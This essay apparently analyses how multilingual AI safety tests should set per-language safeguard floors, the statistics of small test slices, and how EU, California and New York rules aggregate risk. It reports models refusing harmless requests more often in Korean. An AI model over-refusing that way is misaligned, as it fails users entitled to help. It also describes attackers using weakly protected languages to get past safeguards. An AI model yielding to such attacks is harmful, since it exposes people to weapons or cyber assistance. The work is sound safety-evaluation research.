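Because nobody can test every language thoroughly, the Forum suggests three tiers of coverage. The first would have full evaluations in a few high-priority languages, which companies would choose by number of speakers, presence of threat actors, variety of scripts and language families, and available resources. The second would have basic evaluations in additional languages. The third would include a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages and funding for research on some of them. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages than the other tests,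 because attackers can use languages that few ordinary customers use.

The Forum also wants companies to report results by language, dialect or script, type of harm and elicitation method, and to say how often graders disagreed. It advises against relying on "a single aggregate score". Automated graders need a separate check in each language, and the people who design and grade tests should include both native speakers and experts in the relevant weapons or cyberattacks.

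These are good rules for reporting, but the Forum doesn't say how high the minimum should be, or whether a company has to delay a model that falls below it. A company could follow the rules by publishing a poor result in Bengali and still release the model.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 commit companies to even less. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the companies behind them, along with Indian firms such as Sarvam AI. One of the two commitments concerns evaluations in more languages, and Tech Policy Press called it clear but nonbinding. The wording quoted in the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* covers making AI effective across languages and cultures and developing shared datasets, benchmarks and expertise. It sets no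 safety threshold, and a company might satisfy it by better testing how useful its model is in Hindi.

### One threshold for ability, floors for safeguards

The argument for a single threshold is strongest for dangerous capabilities. If a model can help someone make a weapon when asked in English, it has that capability, and poor results in Swahili don't remove it. A separate capability threshold for each language could do harm if it allowed a company to apply strong safeguards only in the languages where the model had crossed it.

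However, English tests may understate what a model can provide, because, as the Forum points out, some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages. A company could repeat its most important tests in a few languages with a large technical literature and use the highest result. It would still have only one threshold, and it would need far fewer tests than if it set a threshold for every language.

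Safeguards are different because attackers can choose the language in which protection is weakest, as in the earlier example of model A. For weapons and serious cyberattacks, good results in English therefore shouldn't offset bad results in other languages.

For the most severe risks, a common floor for all languages is simpler and safer than a different one for each. Instructions for a weapon are equally harmful in any language if they are equally useful. Under the earlier formula for floors, a company can allow more failures where the answers do less harm. Suppose it allows 1% in English, where 80% of the answers that get through are useful. In a language where only 10% are useful, it could allow 8%, a floor of 92 instead of 99. But it would have to measure usefulness again for every new model, and attackers using that language might get more useful answers by asking for them in English.

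#### Protecting the people who speak the language

Besides guarding against attackers, floors for each language protect the people who speak it. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) that one purpose of the joint test was to make safety checks work for everyone. Good safeguards in English don't help someone who asks about self-harm in Telugu, or who receives a scam message that a model wrote in Telugu.

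An average gives speakers of less common languages little protection, especially if it is weighted by usage, whereas a floor for each language guarantees them a minimum level of safety. For everyday harms, a company may have good reason to test differently in each country, since laws and common scams differ, but the level of protection shouldn't depend on how many customers speak the language.

#### Thousands of languages

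No company can test every language with the same care. The joint test used 699 prompts in English. Using as many in each of 7,000 languages would produce about 4.9 million answers to grade. At one minute per answer and 1,800 working hours a year, grading them would take one person about 45 years. A large AI company could afford this, at least occasionally. It would have more trouble finding people who speak each language, understand biological weapons or cyberattacks, and have permission to handle the material. Export controls may also restrict who can see the prompts, and every additional translator or translation service increases the risk of a leak.

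Statistical prediction could help a little with choosing which prompts to test first in a new language. When Zhang and colleagues left a language out of the data, their model still distinguished well between safe and unsafe responses in it, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the score only measures how well the model ranks cases by risk. Responses in a language could be much less safe than predicted on every prompt without changing the ranking much, so a floor still requires real tests.

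A company can also limit what its product does in languages it hasn't tested. It could translate each request into English before filtering it, and block the most dangerous subjects whenever the translation is unreliable. Some harmful requests would still get through, for example if a request for instructions on stealing a car were mistranslated as "warm a car". The approach also wouldn't work for models with downloadable weights, because users can remove the filter. But since companies can't test 7,000 languages, they have reason to set a cautious default for hosted products rather than assume that the English results apply everywhere.

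#### Needless refusals

Floors could lead developers to make models refuse too much in the languages the developers know least about. Lee and colleagues found that models refused harmless requests more often in Korean than in English, in some cases about twice as often. So the models appeared safer in Korean partly because they refused more readily, which also hurt ordinary users. Refusals don't explain the whole difference, since 12 of the 14 models also gave less harmful answers in Korean when they did answer the jailbreaks.

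A badly designed test makes this worse. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using a stolen credit card number. A model that answered these 45 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 85.7%. To meet a 90% floor, its developer would have to make it refuse some of the 45.

The remedy is to remove such prompts and set a separate limit on needless refusals for each language. Any refusal threshold needs such a limit. Lee and colleagues' benchmark suits this because it pairs every harmful task with a harmless one that has similar keywords. A company might require the model to refuse at least 95% of the harmful requests in Korean and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. If the model can't meet both limits, the company can restrict a narrow set of subjects in that language while it improves the safeguards.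 A Twi-speaking nurse should still be able to ask about infections, even if the company isn't yet confident enough to let the model answer detailed questions in Twi about growing viruses.

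## How finely can results be divided before chance decides the verdict?

The most serious technical objection to per-slice floors is that each slice may have too few test prompts for a reliable result. Ten languages and five kinds of harm make 50 slices. If a company divides 5,000 test prompts equally among them, each slice gets 100, which is few enough that a good slice can fall below its floor by chance or a bad one can score above it.

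### False alarms

Suppose a model responds safely to 98% of harmful prompts in every slice, and the company requires at least 95 safe responses out of 100 in each. The chance of six or more failures in any one slice is only 1.55%. But the chance of this happening in at least one of the 50 is:

1 − (1 − 0.0155)⁵⁰ = 54%

The model therefore fails more often than it passes, although its true performance is well above the floor in every slice. Its average over all 5,000 prompts would almost never fall below 95%. In a typical run, its worst slice would score 94% only by chance. The chance of a false alarm would be 14% with ten slices of 100 prompts, and 12% with 50 slices of 200.

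Hospital league tables have the same problem. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, reanalysed death rates at 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper named those with the highest and lowest rates. Chance makes the rates vary more at small trusts, so those trusts are more likely to appear at either end of the table. A language with few test prompts is also more likely to look unusually safe or dangerous.

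### False passes

The same floor can also pass a slice that should fail. If the model is safe 94% of the time in a slice, that slice would still pass a 100-prompt test 44% of the time.

For the worst dangers, a company may want to show that the failure rate is below 1%. A clean result on 100 prompts isn't enough, because a slice with a 1% failure rate would produce one 37% of the time. To have 95% confidence, the company needs a result that such a slice would produce at most 5% of the time. If it allows no failures, the number of prompts n has to satisfy:

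0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If no prompt produces a failure, it takes at least 299 prompts per slice to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, or 14,950 prompts over 50 slices. For a limit of 0.1%, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) puts the figure at 2,995 prompts per slice, or almost 150,000 over 50 slices.

Few good models would pass such a test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, would get through 299 prompts without a failure only 55% of the time, and through all 50 slices about once in ten trillion attempts. The company can allow some failures if it uses more prompts, as the table shows for the same model.

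| Prompts per slice | Failures allowed | Passes one slice | Passes all 50 | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | almost never | 14,950 |
| 473 | 1 | 76% | almost never | 23,650 |
| 1,049 | 5 | 98% | 36% | 52,450 |
| 1,568 | 9 | 99.8% | 93% | 78,400 |

In every row, a slice with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. The extra prompts make false alarms less likely for the good model. An automated grader can handle 78,400 responses, but a person who spent a minute on each would need about 1,300 hours.

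#### When is a prompt a new test?

These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Testers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that resists one of them will probably resist the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, in which m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results:

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, 299 prompts give roughly as much information as 157 independent ones. Correcting for related results made a large difference in Reynolds's small pilot, which had 54 outputs from 18 test items. When Reynolds counted items instead of outputs, the margins of error in four of six groups of labels became too wide to show whether the AI judge did better than one that always gave the same label.

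Repeating the same prompts helps with a different problem, which is that a model's responses to the same prompt vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from a small Llama model with the majority verdict over 20 responses to the same prompt and found that they agreed only 92.5% of the time. In the Norwegian comparison, Gautam and colleagues found that a safe model's score was typically 8.3 points away from its ten-run score after one run, but only 0.9 points away after nine. That precision applies only to the scenarios they tested. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A floor for biology prompts in Swahili concerns the wider population, so the company needs new prompts as well as repeated ones.

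### Certifying every slice or accusing one

When the company certifies that every slice is safe, it can keep the overall chance of error at 5% without making each of the 50 tests stricter. Berger (1980) proved this for products that have to meet several standards at once, in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, a report that became a journal article in 1982. Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for strength, colourfastness, fire resistance and so on. The buyer tests each property at the ordinary error level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

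If the fabric is unacceptable, it falls short of at least one standard. It can be accepted only if it passes the test for that standard by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to pass the other eight tests as well cannot raise its chances. The same 5% limit applies to a model with one unsafe slice, however many slices there are and however their results are correlated.

This approach raises more false alarms, because a good model can fail on any of the 50 slices by chance. Berger also showed that, under some further conditions, no other test in a broad class rejects fewer good products while protecting the buyer equally well. So a company can't expect a cleverer formula to remove the false alarms. It needs more data, or assumptions about how the slices are related.

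A model with several bad slices has even less chance of passing. If two slices are unsafe and their tests are independent, the chance that both pass by luck is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions that researchers may relax the individual tests to compensate for the low chance of passing them all. This would be unwise for AI safeguards, because the test is most likely to wrongly pass a model that narrowly misses one standard and is excellent on the others, and an attacker may need only one weak slice.

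Concluding that a slice fails is different, because each of the 50 tests could wrongly fail a slice. If every slice just met its floor and each independent test had a 5% chance of error, the chance of wrongly failing at least one would be 92%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the 50 tests, which allows each test a 0.1% chance of error. It works even if the tests are related, as *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains.

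With a floor of 95% and 100 prompts in each of 50 slices, the two standards of proof give these results:

- With no more than one failure, the company can certify the slice.
- With 14 or more failures, a critic can say that the slice is below the floor.
- With 2 to 13 failures, the evidence is too weak for either claim.

A model that is 98% safe would have two or more failures in about 60% of its slices, so most slices would be undecided. The earlier rule, which allowed five failures, gives a verdict on every slice only because it does not account for this uncertainty. The burden of proof then determines whether an undecided slice delays the release, as it does for a score between two cut-offs.

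An undecided slice may be as safe as a certified one. If English passes and Swahili doesn't, the company would have to test the difference between them directly before claiming that the model is less safe in Swahili. Slices may also overlap, since a biology question in Swahili belongs to two of them. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which audits medical AI, resamples patients 2,000 times so that the correction accounts for people who belong to several groups.

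### Margins of error and second tests

A company can reduce false alarms and false passes by reporting a range for each slice. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual formula for such ranges is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred test items. If all 100 responses are safe, it gives a margin of error of zero. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 96.3% to 100%. For 97 safe responses out of 100, it runs from 91.5% to 99.0%, so the true rate could be above or below a 95% floor. They also point out that a large benchmark can have small slices, so each slice needs its own range.

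The company still has to decide what to do when the range includes the threshold. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical method from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a 25% danger threshold. Few people would call a model harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%. The paper argues for decision rules based on probabilities, such as requiring a 95% chance that the model is on the safe side of the threshold. The required probability should depend on the stakes. Kaur derives it from the harm of releasing an unsafe model relative to the harm of an unnecessary delay, so a more catastrophic danger requires stronger evidence.

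Outsiders often can't calculate these ranges. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful responses and tests.

#### Retesting suspect slices

When a slice fails, the company can retest it with fresh prompts. In the false-alarm example, suppose every slice that scores below 95% gets another 400 prompts and fails only if it scores below 95% on those too. The chance that the 98% model fails at least one slice drops from 54% to less than one in 10,000. On average, the company would need only about 310 extra prompts across all slices. A slice that is 90% safe would still pass only about 6% of the time, almost always on the first test.

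The second test should be judged separately from the first, because the slices that fail the first time include a disproportionate number of unlucky ones. In simulated clinical trials, this effect meant that the ordinary 95% range for the worst-looking group of patients contained the true value only 81% of the time (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*).

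Retesting also gives bad slices another chance to pass. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad slice and a company can test twice, the bad slice will pass almost 10% of the time. Allowing 2.5% per test keeps the total within 5%, but raises the number of clean prompts needed for each test from 299 to 368. The company should fix the number of retests in advance, since a bad slice that can be retested indefinitely will eventually pass.

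#### Using better attacks instead of more prompts

Testing for very rare failures may take more ordinary prompts than is practical. Kaur suggests using attacks that distinguish more sharply between safe and unsafe models. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. In Kaur's example, about 4,400 ordinary prompts would be needed to provide as much evidence.

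The percentages are illustrative, and a company could estimate the first only by trying the campaign on models known to be unsafe. It would have to do so in each important language, since attacks can become less effective when translated. The whole campaign also counts as one test, because an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, hasn't run 100 independent trials.

### Borrowing evidence from other slices

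Partial pooling is a way to estimate each slice's safety from its own results and those of related slices. A simple version is:

estimate = (n × the slice's own rate + m × the average rate) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of prompts in the slice, and m is the weight given to the average, measured in prompts. Statisticians usually estimate m from the data, and it is larger when the slices resemble each other. In this example, the average is 98%, each slice has 100 prompts and the floor is 95%.

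| Slice | True rate | Observed rate | Estimate if m = 50 | Estimate if m = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary but unlucky | 98 | 94 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
| Truly unsafe | 90 | 90 | 92.7 | 95.3 |

With m at 50, the unlucky slice passes after pooling and the unsafe one still fails. With m at 200, both pass. If 49 slices are almost identical, their similarity can produce a large m, so the safer and more uniform they are, the more they can hide the one exception. Their good results again offset bad ones, this time within the estimate for a single slice.

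Pooling assumes that, before anyone sees the results, there is no reason to expect any particular slice to differ from the rest. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The assumption may be reasonable for ten ways of wording a request, but not for English and Twi if the developer trained its filter mainly on English.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend pooling for AI tests with fewer than 20 results each, and say it removes the need for a separate correction for multiple comparisons. But pooling protects against false alarms by pulling extreme results towards the average, so this protection is only as reliable as the assumption that the slices are related.

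In one set of trials simulated by Wolbers and colleagues, a drug worked in general but had no effect in one of 25 overlapping groups of patients. That group looked worst in 51% of trials without pooling and in 63% to 67% with pooling, because pooling left fewer of the other groups with extreme results by chance. But pooling also made the drug look better in that group than it was, and the 95% ranges contained the true effect only 73% to 93% of the time, compared with 95% without pooling.

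Pooling was therefore better for finding the bad group but worse for measuring how bad it was. A company could use pooling to choose which groups to retest, then judge each of those groups on its own new results.

The pooling method also matters. In an earlier study of the same problem, *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), a common method called ridge found the exceptional group only 20% of the time, while another called the horseshoe found it 65% of the time. The horseshoe pulls most groups strongly towards the average but allows a few to stay far from it if the evidence is strong enough.

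The choice between raw and pooled estimates can reverse a trial's apparent result. Wolbers and colleagues reanalysed GALLIUM, a trial of a new lymphoma drug. In patients with low-risk disease, the raw hazard ratio was 1.17, meaning that the disease progressed or patients died at a higher rate on the new drug. All six pooled estimates were between 0.68 and 0.89, which favours the drug. The raw estimate's range was 0.63 to 2.19, so the pooled estimates may be right, but someone who saw only those would not know that the raw result for this group was worse on the new drug.

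#### Small hospitals

Pooling is most dangerous when the slices with the least data are also the least safe. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, publishes death rates after heart attacks, and its method pulled the rates for small hospitals towards the national average of about 15%. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, examined 377,615 cases at 4,289 hospitals and found that small hospitals as a group clearly had higher death rates, which the published figures concealed. No single small hospital had enough patients to show that its own estimate was wrong.

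Languages could have the same problem, since those with the fewest test prompts may also have the weakest safeguards. George and colleagues adjusted each hospital's estimate towards those of hospitals with similar patient numbers and facilities. A company could likewise pool a language's results with those of related languages, but it needs evidence about which languages are similar. The amount of training text is a poor guide, as Claude's scores in Thai and Hungarian showed. The company can check its method by adding up its estimates for all the languages with little data and comparing the total with their combined test results.

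### Who chooses the slices?

Using fewer slices makes each verdict more reliable without assuming anything about how the slices are related. If the company divides its 5,000 prompts among ten slices instead of 50, each slice gets 500. The 98% model would then almost never fail a 95% floor, and a slice that is 94% safe would pass about 20% of the time instead of 44%. But merging slices can hide a failure, as it did with model A, so the company has to choose which distinctions to keep.

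Threat models are the best guide to which combinations of risk category and language need their own floor. If attackers are likely to try a combination, or a successful answer would be especially harmful, it should have its own floor and a large sample. The company can still check finer slices for warning signs. A bad result for transliterated Hindi, for example, could trigger a test on fresh prompts without immediately failing the model.

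A company that chooses its slices after seeing the results has an incentive to merge a weak slice into a strong one. It can also gain from testing too little. With 20 prompts, a slice that is 90% safe has a 39% chance of meeting an observed floor of 95%, compared with 6% with 100 prompts. Requiring the company to prove safety reverses the incentive to test too little, because even with a perfect score, it needs at least 59 prompts to show with 95% confidence that a slice is at least 95% safe.

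Companies could limit these choices by publishing the slices, sample sizes, floors and retesting rules before they test the model. Kaur recommends this kind of advance registration, which is already common in medical trials. Kaur also recommends private test sets that independent bodies maintain. Because new attacks appear, the company could add slices at any time, but it could remove or merge them only before the next model's tests, with a public explanation.

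Publishing the list also shows the developer where to improve its safeguards, which helps unless the developer neglects everything else. An outside body could choose some slices itself and keep them secret until the model is final. If 5 of 100 languages have weak safeguards and the body picks 20 at random, it has a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. The developer can't know which languages will be tested, so it has a reason to protect all of them.

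The US government has begun to build something similar for general AI testing. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside researchers and specialists can contribute datasets, and NIST will run leading models on them. The programme's stated aim is to help developers understand how their models perform, a more modest goal than deciding which models can be released.

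An outside body could make poor choices too. It may know less than the company about new attacks, or add so many slices that no model could pass. It should therefore have to give a threat model for each slice and stay within a published limit on false alarms. For instance, it could choose sample sizes that give a model with half the permitted failure rate at least a 90% chance of passing every slice. If it wanted more slices, it would have to provide more test prompts.

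## Do laws and codes ask for a verdict on each risk or one overall?

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice has to find each serious risk acceptable, and the overall risk as well. California and New York let companies choose how to combine their results. None of the three sets a minimum for each language.

### Two verdicts in the European code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's AI Office can enforce the Act's rules on new models from August 2026 and on older ones from August 2027 (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code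 of Practice*).

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must also look for other large-scale risks its model might create. For each of the four, the signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For any other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

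The company then has to explain how it will decide whether "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. Both decisions need a safety margin, in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. The company may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

A low cyber risk therefore can't offset a high biological one. The second verdict could also stop a model like D in the earlier example, which stayed within every separate limit but exceeded the limit on the total.

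However, the company writes the criteria for both verdicts, and the Code has no formula for calculating the overall risk. Companies may express their estimates in words such as "moderate", which can't be added up. A company could declare the overall risk acceptable just because it had accepted each individual risk. It would have to justify this to the AI Office, but the Code gives the Office no numerical limit to check the decision against.

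#### Measurable, but still an average

A measurable threshold can also be met overall even if a model does poorly on part of the test. The Future of Life Institute compared company frameworks with the Code in November 2025 and found that most thresholds were described in words rather than numbers. xAI, the developer of Grok, was an exception. Its August 2025 framework required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on a biology and chemistry benchmark.

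Suppose such a benchmark had 1,000 restricted queries, 40 of them in Swahili. A model that answered all 40 and refused the rest would pass with an answer rate of 4%. Under the Code, a company couldn't rely on this rate alone for biological weapons, because the tiers must be based on what the model can do. But it could use the rate as an additional measure, and the Code wouldn't require it to split the rate by language.

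#### Do the testing rules cover languages?

The Code requires testers to draw out the model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods. They must do this at least as well as the attackers in the company's threat scenarios could, and give the model the tools it is likely to have in real products. They must also test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and other attacks. The tests must cover relevant modalities, such as text and images, but the Code has no equivalent requirement for languages.

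There is a good argument that the Code requires multilingual tests anyway. If the attackers in a scenario can translate their requests, English-only tests don't match what they can do. But the Code requires safeguard tests only at an "appropriate" breadth and depth, so a company could reply that it had tested the languages that mattered. The AI Office would have to argue the point case by case.

The Office would at least have some evidence, because companies have to send it all the test results that help explain a risk, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. But those samples could easily miss a problem like that of model A from the earlier example, which passed on average but answered 38% of harmful requests about biology in Swahili. If each of its six slices had the same number of prompts, about 6.3% of the samples would be harmful answers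 of this kind, and five random samples would include at least one only 28% of the time. The Office can ask for more samples, but it would need a reason to suspect a problem.

If someone discovers the weakness after release and it seriously undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable, the company has to update its report.

#### One rule that says "all"

The Code is strictest when a company claims that a new model is no more dangerous than one it already assessed. If the claim holds, the company can skip independent outside testing of that risk. One condition is that the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are "all" lower than or equal to the older model's.

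Suppose the older model scored 60, 50 and 40 on three biology benchmarks and the new one scores 30, 20 and 45. The average falls from 50 to 32, but the new model qualifies only if the five-point rise on the third benchmark is too small to increase the risk materially.

Some allowance for measurement error is necessary. With ten independent benchmarks and no ties, a new model exactly as capable as the old one would score lower on all ten only about once in 1,000 comparisons. The Code therefore ignores differences within a negligible margin of error, but it also requires a wide safety margin for uncertain measurements and doesn't explain how to balance the two. Each benchmark score can itself be an average over languages, so even under this rule a low score in one language can offset a high score in another.

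### California lets companies choose

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must publish and follow a framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards and reviews them before release.

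The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
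- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

Any one of these is enough to meet the definition, so it doesn't average over dangers. But an attack in which a hacker closely directs the model may fall outside the second item, and everyday harms such as scams usually fall outside all three.

The law doesn't specify how a company should get from test results to a verdict. A company could use a mean, a worst-case rule or expert judgement, as long as it describes its approach to thresholds and then follows its framework. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

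This freedom gives companies a reason not to make specific promises. If a company promises to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests in every supported language, it breaks the law by releasing a model that misses that floor in one language. A company that promises only "appropriate" safeguards takes much less legal risk. A company can also replace a floor with an average if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

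*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study from before the law took effect, found that companies kept discretion at key decision points. It concluded that outsiders have little basis for judging companies' practices without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight.

#### What companies have to disclose

When a company releases a new model, it must publish a list of the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law doesn't require those assessments to cover every listed language, so a company could list 40 languages and summarise tests in English alone.

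A company that knew its model had a serious safety failure in Swahili but published only a reassuring average score might break the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company that never tested its model in Swahili might not know about the failure.

An earlier version of the bill would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded their thresholds, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law requires summaries of results instead. The Assembly's September analysis described the bill as "very light-touch".

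AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A list of risk categories, languages and test conditions written into law in 2025 could already be missing important attacks. This is a reason to keep such lists and minimum scores out of the law, but the law could still require companies to disclose a breakdown of their results. For example, California could require a company to report results for each supported language it tested and list those it didn't, without setting a pass mark.

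In November 2026, California's government proposed a larger change. A report announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. If California adopts these recommendations, it will have to decide how to combine a model's results, a decision it now leaves to companies.

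### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act originally required companies to publish a safety protocol. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law instead requires a framework describing how the developer handles thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York companies are therefore as free as Californian ones to average their results.

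New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, differs in that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under it, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office might use this power to require more detailed reporting.

Three major proposals in Congress would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block models it found dangerous, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release. None of the three is law. A regulator with the power to block releases would still have to decide, as a company does, whether a severe weakness in one language makes the whole model dangerous.

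### Which rules would catch model A?

Suppose a company wants to release model A and Swahili is one of its supported languages.

| Instrument | Can a low risk in one category excuse a high one in another? | Would it catch the failure in Swahili biology? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | No | Possibly, if the AI Office insists on tests that match attackers who can translate |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the company's framework allows it | Only if the company's own framework has a floor for each language |
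| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, if the company's framework allows it | Only if the company's framework has such a floor, or the new office can require one and does |

The New Delhi commitments set no safety threshold, so they wouldn't catch it either. The EU Code is the most likely to catch it, but only after someone tests the model in Swahili and the AI Office treats the result as serious. Under the two state laws, the company could lawfully release model A if its framework used the plain mean and the company made no misleading statements.

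### Lessons from drinking water

EU drinking water rules address both kinds of offsetting. They limit most individual pesticides to 0.1 micrograms per litre and all pesticides together to 0.5. Water with 0.3 micrograms per litre of one pesticide fails even if it contains no others. Water with 0.09 micrograms per litre of each of six pesticides also fails, because the total is 0.54. The EU's AI code likewise requires a limit on each risk and a limit on all risks together, but it doesn't set numbers for them.

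Drinking water rules in the United States had a problem more like the one with languages. When chlorine reacts with natural material in water, it forms chemicals called trihalomethanes, which may cause cancer. Under older rules, a water company could average a year of samples from across its pipe network and compare the result with a limit of 80 micrograms per litre. If four places had averages of 50, 50, 60 and 140, the network passed with 75, although trihalomethane levels in the fourth place were well above the limit. In 2006, the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a rule that applies the limit to the yearly average at each sampling place.

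A water company could reduce trihalomethanes by using less chlorine, but that might leave dangerous germs in the water, so the agency issued a second rule on germs at the same time. A minimum refusal rate similarly needs a limit on needless refusals.

The comparison works best for people who depend on one language, who are in much the same position as people who depend on one tap. It works less well for misuse, because attackers seek out the weakest language, while trihalomethane contamination involves no attacker. The water rule still averages over time, because the main worry is long exposure. That would be a poor model for weapons, where a single complete answer might be enough.

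The other difference is measurement. Two competent laboratories should find about the same amount of a chemical in the same water, but two red teams can get very different results from the same model. Water companies can also survey their networks for the places with the highest levels, and those places tend to stay much the same from year to year, while an AI company's next model may be weak in different languages from its last one. A law that copied the water limits would therefore also have to specify how hard testers must try and who chooses the languages.
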